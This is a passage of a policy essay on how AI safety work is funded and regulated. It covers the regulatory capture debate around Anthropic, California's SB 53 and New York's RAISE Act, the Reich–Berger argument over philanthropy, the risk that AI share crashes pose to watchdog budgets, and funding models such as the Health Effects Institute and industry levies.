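**Industry standards.** The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' trade body, publishes guidance on testing dangerous capabilities. When the companies announced the forum in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies creating AI have a responsibility to keep it safe and under human control. The linguist Emily Bender said the companies were launching it to try to avoid regulation by claiming they could regulate themselves.

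Such guidance can gain some legal weight. California, for example, requires large AI developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices" in their safety plans. If most of the specialists who write those practices work for the labs, the companies help decide what counts as a satisfactory plan. But the law doesn't require anyone to follow the Forum's guidance, and there is no clear evidence yet that this guidance has weakened a company's plan.

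All four routes may become better funded as AI employees give away their shares. Grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy will be able to pay for more access, and Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, predicts that they will become "very powerful, very quickly".

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the capture of laws or government agencies rather than nonprofits. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about being afraid of AI.

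A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements. Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it.

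The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks himself still held stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI, though he disputed the paper's account of his conflicts of interest. Neither his interests nor Anthropic's commercial interests prove him right or wrong about the company.

Sincere belief in AI safety doesn't rule out regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed legal competition. Safety advocates could be like the Baptists, and Anthropic could be like both groups. Whether capture has occurred depends on what the rules do and how they came about.

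In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. Critics should say what rule would have served the public, show that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry deliberately caused the departure.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic's clearest documented influence was on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophes. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of the changes and publicly credited Anthropic. The company then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

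Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to major changes.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost | Developers of the largest models with over $500M in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100M on computing to train such models | Developers with over $500M in yearly revenue |
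| Main duties | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours; don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1M per violation | $10M, then $30M for later violations | $1M, then $3M for later violations |
| Position of the labs | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count | Anthropic took no official position, and Clark criticised it | Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it |

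The text of these laws does not support the claim that they protect big companies from start-ups, because most start-ups never train a model large enough to be covered. California places some lighter duties on smaller companies that train the very largest models, such as publishing basic information about them, but very few companies with less than $500 million in revenue could afford to train one. The $500 million threshold in California's final law spares more companies from the heavier duties than the threshold of about $100 million that Anthropic suggested in July 2025.

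A more plausible version of the charge is that SB 53 burdens some competitors more than Anthropic. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law cost it little, while a large competitor that had done less would have to catch up. But the extra cost is small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, which is unlikely to drive out a competitor. The companies may benefit more if a mild law makes a stricter one seem less necessary.

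Some evidence suggests that SB 53 departed from the public interest in the industry's favour, if the experts' report is a fair measure of that interest. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. It is unclear who secured this change. Business groups opposed the bill, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for the audits to be removed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, joined Anthropic's Trust in January 2026, but the report had recommended more outside scrutiny than the law requires.

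New York moved much further towards what companies wanted. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. This fits Sacks's account poorly, because Anthropic had not campaigned for the original bill. Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, its other main author, replied that he had designed it to exclude them. Trade groups and investors wanted a veto, while Hochul wanted New York's law to resemble California's. Any of these pressures could explain the changes.

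Neither law therefore meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture by Anthropic. Both are compatible with the weaker claim that governors and legislators were reluctant to pass rules that the largest companies strongly opposed.

Anthropic's later requests are a better test of the charge. In July 2026 the company called for mandatory independent evaluation and a government power to slow or block dangerous models, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient". Such a power could delay Anthropic's own products, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive. But approval systems can also favour established companies that can afford lawyers and testing, so the exemptions would matter a great deal.

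Anthropic's position on China fits its commercial interests more closely. It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, and curbs on competitors that train their models on the outputs of American models. Public First Action also lists chip controls among its priorities, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic justifies these policies on national security grounds, and many people with no stake in the company agree. But the policies would burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors far more than Anthropic, so they are stronger evidence for Sacks's view than SB 53 is.

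### Money spent against regulation

Leading the Future and Meta say they want to protect innovation from a confusing mix of state laws. That concern is reasonable for some AI laws, particularly those that cover ordinary businesses using AI, but it is a weak argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because start-ups are mostly exempt from both. If a federal law overrode these two without replacing their requirements, most of the direct savings would go to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and a few others, while the public would bear any increase in risk.

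The donors openly want weaker or fewer state rules, so the industry's intention is easy to establish by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The results are mixed. NOTUS reports that attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because of opposition in both parties. In one case, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sacks had supported the order, so opponents of state regulation had an ally in the White House, access that Anthropic lacked.

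Companies did better in the states. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed or criticised California's SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, so it is unclear how much the companies influenced the veto.

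The timing in New York is more suggestive of influence. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, raised about $50 million by the end of the year, and named Bores as its first target in November. Hochul obtained the weaker version of his bill in December. She may have noticed the threat to legislators who regulate AI, but Trump was also preparing his order against state laws during the negotiations, and California had just passed a milder law that she could copy. No public document or statement shows that the super PAC changed her mind.

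## What would make this funding more independent and publicly accountable?

Safety donors pay for work that may change laws, company practices and the direction of a scientific field, and most of the people affected had no say in choosing the donors. Reich, the Stanford political theorist, and Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, have argued for about 15 years over whether rich donors need the public's approval to fund such work. They debated it again before an audience in July 2026, and Asterisk published an edited transcript.

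### Reich and Berger on private wealth and public power

Reich argues that a large gift is an exercise of power because it turns private wealth into public influence, and that in a democracy power deserves scrutiny even when the person using it means well. Taxpayers also subsidise the gift, and the law lets a foundation last forever while answering to almost nobody. Reich therefore thinks donors need a better justification than a sincere belief about what is good. He says they can justify their gifts by funding slow, risky experiments that companies and elected politicians avoid. When an experiment works, he thinks the donor should ask the public, usually through a legislature, whether to adopt it, and accept the decision.

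Berger began at GiveWell, helping people decide where to give a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and he sees a billionaire's giving as broadly the same thing. He thinks people should be free to act on their own idea of a good world, and finds Reich's view of the public sphere "almost imperial". He adds that donors can help groups that markets and voters neglect. The people who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections or pay enough to interest a drug company. Farm animals can't vote either, and people who would move to a city if it allowed more housing can't vote there.

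The comparison with small donors is the weakest part of Berger's case. Someone who gives $100 to a safety group has no effect on what the field studies. Coefficient supplied most of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, so its choices largely determine which questions researchers have the money to study. Berger accepts part of this criticism. He says the tax rules have "plutocratic biases", because donors avoid capital gains tax on donated shares that have risen in value, and those in higher tax brackets get a larger subsidy.

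Reich's case is weakest on which public has to approve. He concedes that his framework doesn't directly apply to global giving, because there is no world government to ask. An AI disaster could also cross borders, so approval by the US Congress would leave out most of the people at risk. It is also unclear how his standard applies to watchdogs. A legislature can adopt and expand a successful school programme, but it can't do the same with a report that a company's model is dangerous. A group that needed political approval before it criticised AI companies might wait a long time, especially when those companies and their investors spend heavily on elections.

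Berger, quoted in TNW, argues that building guardrails is a natural role for philanthropy, because government moves more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. On this view, philanthropy provides a public good until regulators are ready. This is close to Reich's idea of philanthropy as an experiment that government may later adopt, except that nobody has set a date or a test for handing the work to regulators. Reich also warns that donors risk becoming a "plutocratic force" the more they try to change public policy. Berger's argument therefore seems stronger for research and testing, and Reich's for attempts to change the law.

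The two men agree more than their opening positions suggest. Reich thinks wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He recommends giving through organisations like Coefficient to get around this. (He was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation.) This would distribute idle money faster, but it would also let one organisation decide where more of it goes, which conflicts somewhat with his worry about concentrated power.

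### Have rich donors drawn attention away from present harms?

Some critics object mainly to how donors have used their power. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined future systems and ignored harms companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that a philosophy popular with wealthy donors had made speculative dangers look more urgent than documented ones.

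The funding figures give this complaint some support. In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and similar areas. AI safety funding is perhaps $1.75 billion in 2026. The comparison is incomplete because other foundations, universities and governments also pay for research on present harms, but the gap is large enough to affect which careers look secure to a young researcher.

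Worrying about catastrophe does not seem to make the public worry less about other AI risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained the greater concern. However, a Senate office with one AI specialist can't work on both kinds of risk as easily as a person can worry about both.

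If Moskovitz and Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would probably have spent more on malaria or farm animals, judging by the rest of their giving, and not on algorithmic bias. The critics therefore have a stronger case when they say safety donors have influenced who becomes an expert and whose views are heard than when they imply that the donors took money from work on present harms.

### What happens to the watchdogs if AI shares crash?

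Anthropic's first two weeks as a listed company showed how quickly charitable wealth held in its shares can change. On 24 November, Dina (2026) reported the drop in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. By 3 December the shares had reached $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Canelakes calculates that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the company match are worth about $136 billion at $83 a share. At $123.18 they are worth about $200 billion, an increase of around $65 billion in nine days without any new pledges.

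A long fall would do more damage than a bad week. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, estimated from option prices that Nvidia, the chipmaker, had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expected AI shares to crash at a time when other investments were falling too, so donors with mixed holdings would also have less to give. He worried as well that the public would dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for a bubble. Safety groups could then lose money and political support together. (Todd disclosed that about half of his own shareholdings were in AI companies.)

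Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets 70% of it from donors whose wealth comes from AI. If AI shares halved in value and did not recover, donors who give a fixed percentage of their wealth would immediately cut their grants from $14 million to $7 million a year. If they instead based grants on the average value of their shares over three years, they would make the same cut gradually.

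| Income, in millions | Before the fall | Grants follow at once | Averaged: year 1 | Averaged: year 2 | Averaged: year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors with AI wealth | $14.0 | $7.0 | $11.7 | $9.3 | $7.0 |
| Other sources | $6.0 | $6.0 | $6.0 | $6.0 | $6.0 |
| Total | $20.0 | $13.0 | $17.7 | $15.3 | $13.0 |
| Change | | −35% | −12% | −23% | −35% |

If $5 million of the budget goes on rent, computing and contracts that the evaluator can't quickly cancel, the money left for staff falls from $15 million to $8 million. Nearly half the staff may then lose their jobs. Averaging doesn't prevent this, but it gives the evaluator two years to look for other funders.

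If the evaluator published a finding serious enough to halve AI shares, it would eventually lose the same 35%, even if every donor behaved perfectly.

Past experience suggests that grants don't always fall when markets do. A donor who owns far more than they give each year can keep spending through a crash. Coefficient Giving has described its available assets falling by half and then recovering half of the loss. Its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that falling share prices led it to revise its plans midway through 2022. It still recommended over $650 million in grants that year, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. The sudden gap in safety funding that winter came from FTX's collapse.

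Safety groups also have erratic incomes for reasons unrelated to share prices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay based partly on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by drawing on savings, and spent $2.9 million that year. These figures may overstate the problem, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised. But without those savings, Redwood might not have been around to help investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026.

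Safety budgets that depend on AI shares may shrink while the danger is growing, because shares can fall when interest rates rise or when competitors sell equally powerful models for much less. The logic of mission hedging applies when shares fall because progress has stalled, since safety groups may then have less to do.

### What could change?

The main remedies each address a different part of the problem, and funders or governments have tried a version of most of them.

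| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves open | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors' stakes | Outsiders can look for conflicts | Donors lose some privacy | The conflict itself | In part: some funders and recipients name donors, but none of the main grantmakers regularly publishes what its donors own |
| Selling shares early | Budgets and judgments depend less on AI companies | Possibly most of the future gains | Donors' friendships and beliefs | No main safety donor is known to have sold most of a stake |
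| Multi-year grants or endowments | Recipients can survive a crash or an angry donor | Ties up a lot of money at once | Who chose the recipient | Coefficient makes some two- and three-year grants; no endowed evaluator is known |
| Pooled funds with independent selection | No single payer chooses the research | Slower decisions | Payers can leave, or share an interest | The UK's Alignment Project, in part |
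| Compulsory levy on AI companies | Companies can't withdraw money from a critic | Needs a law | Politicians control the rate and the spending | New York, from 2027, to fund a state office |
| Government funding | A democratic mandate and no shares involved | Taxpayers' money, and public pay rates | Changes of government | The UK's and US government's AI testing bodies |

### Disclosure and early sales

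A useful disclosure would name the donor and the company and give the stake's rough size, its share of the donor's wealth, any voting rights it carries, and when the donor plans to sell. Grantmakers could publish this annually at little cost. Moskovitz and Tuna could do part of it now by naming the nonprofit that holds their former Anthropic shares.

Readers often don't know how much to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The experiment was artificial, and a published list of shareholdings would mostly help journalists and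 specialist reviewers. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect disclosure to solve the problem.

Selling the shares directly reduces the conflict of interest. One commenter on Todd's essay urged safety donors to divest, comparing them to climate donors who invest in oil companies. Another suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund so that the donor couldn't profit personally. The first commenter replied, it seems rightly, that most people would still love to give away a billion dollars and would be reluctant to support anything that prevented it.

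Todd was torn, mainly because of the cost. He imagined AI companies growing from 5% of the stock market to 50%. If other shares stayed flat, AI shares would have to rise 19-fold, and the whole market would rise 1.9-fold. A donor who had switched to an index fund would then have a tenth as much money as one who had kept AI shares, in the situation where AI mattered most. The sacrifice would probably be smaller today, because AI companies already make up much more than 5% of the market. The critic answered that the extra billions would be useless if they arrived too late to prevent a disaster.

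As a compromise, a donor could commit in advance to selling a fixed fraction of its shares every quarter once the lockup ends. This would give up some of the gains but remove most suspicion about the timing of sales. Large holders would have to sell slowly anyway, because a quick sale could push the price down sharply. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, has 847 million shares, almost as many as the 980 million in the company's record listing.

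### Money that lasts

Paying the hypothetical evaluator $20 million a year forever would require a $400 million endowment, assuming a 5% annual payout. Guaranteeing only five years would require a little over $90 million if the money earned 4% a year. The shorter guarantee seems better for a field that changes this fast, because a permanent endowment would also protect an evaluator that had stopped doing useful work. The money has to be held outside AI shares, or the recipient would take on the donor's financial stake in AI companies.

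Pollard quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal research charity, as saying that effective altruists learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A long grant reduces this reliance only for a while. An evaluator in the fourth year of a five-year grant has as much reason to please the donor as one on a yearly grant, unless another funder might pay for the sixth year.

### The Health Effects Institute

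Carmakers and their regulator faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of exhaust fumes, but the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science. In 1980 they jointly founded the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that both sides fund. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

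Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, explained how it keeps its sponsors at a distance. He was its president, so this is the institute's own account:

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee chooses projects by open competition.
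3. A separate committee reviews every result.
4. The institute publishes all findings, favourable or not, together with the reviewers' commentary.
5. Sponsors can suggest priorities for each five-year plan, but cannot choose, supervise or review studies.
6. The institute takes no positions on policy.

The best evidence that this works is a reanalysis from 2000. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the government had used them to set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups and some legislators doubted the results, so the Health Effects Institute arranged an independent reanalysis of the original data. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2025*, the reanalysis confirmed the findings. This strengthened the case for stricter air pollution rules, even though the car industry helped fund the institute.

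The institute was slow from the start. When US government auditors examined it in 1986, it had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed four, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. If an AI evaluator took six years to finish its first few studies, the models it had studied would no longer be in use.

The balance between the sponsors is also fragile. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, a cut that nobody at the institute could have prevented. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to the same programme, industry's share of the combined funding rose from 55% to 70%. But the EPA more than doubled its payments for energy research, from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, and HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a new EPA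 grant towards the institute's plan for 2025–2030.

An AI version of the Health Effects Institute might have a board that the US government and the frontier labs chose jointly, with separate committees to select the work and to review it. The Alignment Project comes closest so far, but unlike the institute, it doesn't have two opposed sponsors who would each complain if the other gained control.

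Some safety groups would dislike the ban on policy positions. A body under that rule could report that a model helps people make biological weapons, but couldn't recommend a pause. The field would still need campaigners, who would have to find other donors.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International, the cigarette company, funded a foundation that claimed to be independent but failed to convince most of the public health community. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in September 2017 with the stated aim of ending smoking. It said it was free from anyone else's control or influence, but its tax returns showed Philip Morris as its only funder, according to TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The tobacco industry also helped fund the event where the foundation formally launched.

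A Philip Morris executive in Thailand, quoted in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Philip Morris Thailand denies involvement in activities of Foundation*, said the rules prohibited the company from influencing how the foundation spent its money or chose its focus. The World Health Organization and many leading schools of public health still refused to work with the foundation. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris Phony Foundation* argues that the "firewall" was breaking down and that the foundation coordinated closely with the company. STOP's *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* claims that the foundation spent most of its money on public relations. Both groups campaign against the tobacco industry, so their accounts are hostile, but the boycott did happen. Researchers who took the foundation's money risked having colleagues ignore their work, regardless of its quality.

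The foundation and Philip Morris announced the end of their agreement in September 2023, and the foundation changed its name the following May. It is still funded mostly by investments it built up with Philip Morris's money, according to TobaccoTactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. It therefore has a reserve that no donor can take back, which many safety groups want. Such an endowment protects an organisation's future decisions, but it cannot change who founded the organisation or why, and critics still distrust the foundation.

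Cigarette makers had spent decades deceiving the public about their product, and no AI company has a comparable record. But the written rules for the research they funded were similar to the Health Effects Institute's, since both barred the funder from directing the work. The institute also had a second sponsor with opposite interests, committees that the sponsors did not appoint, and a habit of publishing results that one of the sponsors disliked. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has none of these yet, and the company owns it outright.

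### Levies on companies

Companies cannot choose whether to pay a levy. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Listed companies and stockbrokers must pay for it. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts the fees for 2026 at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million.

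The method of dividing the bill would suit AI well. The board's budget determines the total, and each listed company pays a share based on its market value. If a $200 million levy for AI evaluation were split between companies worth $1.5 trillion and $1 trillion, they would pay $120 million and $80 million. They would still pay those amounts if both lost half their value, so a crash that halved philanthropic grants would not reduce this income.

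Politics threatens the audit regulator more than the stock market does. The regulator survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, and in December 2025 it cut its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The PCAOB (2025) put its new budget at $362.1 million, and total fees fell by almost a fifth from the previous year. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve the budget. Its chair, Paul Atkins, called the fee a tax on public companies and the commission's oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority, as King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports. That oversight may make the board more accountable, but a government hostile to auditing rules could also use it to underfund the regulator without repealing any of them.

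Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show a different danger. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee to apply to sell a new drug, which is now over $4 million per application. Fees cover around two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law. Patients benefited from faster decisions, as the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to government auditors.

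The deadlines may have made drug approvals somewhat less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the agency had approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market. The FDA disputed the data. If Carpenter was right, the harm came more from the terms attached to the money than from the money itself. An AI levy could avoid this problem by charging companies whether or not they want a model approved, and by keeping them out of negotiations over how fast evaluators work.

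New York has gone further than any lab or donor toward independent, publicly accountable funding. The final version of its RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to share the cost of the state office that will oversee them and to file disclosure statements every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Earlier versions of the bill and California's law had no such levy. New York dropped some of the bill's toughest rules but gave the regulator an income that doesn't depend on donations. Governor Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

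The levy pays for a regulator, so it won't replace grants to groups like METR unless the regulator hires them. The levy could also disappear if the courts or Congress override state AI laws. No lab appears to have volunteered for a general levy on the industry to fund independent research, although Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money for its evaluators.

### Government funding

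Reich would presumably like government funding best, because voters can remove the people who choose the research. Governments can also afford to pay for it. But TNW reports Berger as saying that the AI institutes in the US and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. This is probably because frontier labs pay much more.

A change of government can also redirect public work on AI safety. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward American competitiveness. Many safety researchers regretted the change, but it was an exercise of democratic accountability. A donor with a long horizon can keep funding unfashionable research through several elections, which Reich himself counts among philanthropy's strengths.

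Mixing the sources seems more promising than replacing one with another. Suppose the imaginary evaluator gets $8 million of its $20 million from a levy and $4 million each from government grants, donors with AI wealth and other donors. If AI shares halve, it loses $2 million, or 10% of its income, compared with 35% before. But if a hostile government halves both the levy and the grants, it loses $6 million, or 30%. The evaluator would have swapped most of its exposure to the stock market for exposure to politics. It would still be safer, because AI shares and public funding are less likely to fall in the same year, and it would have good reason to keep some private donors.
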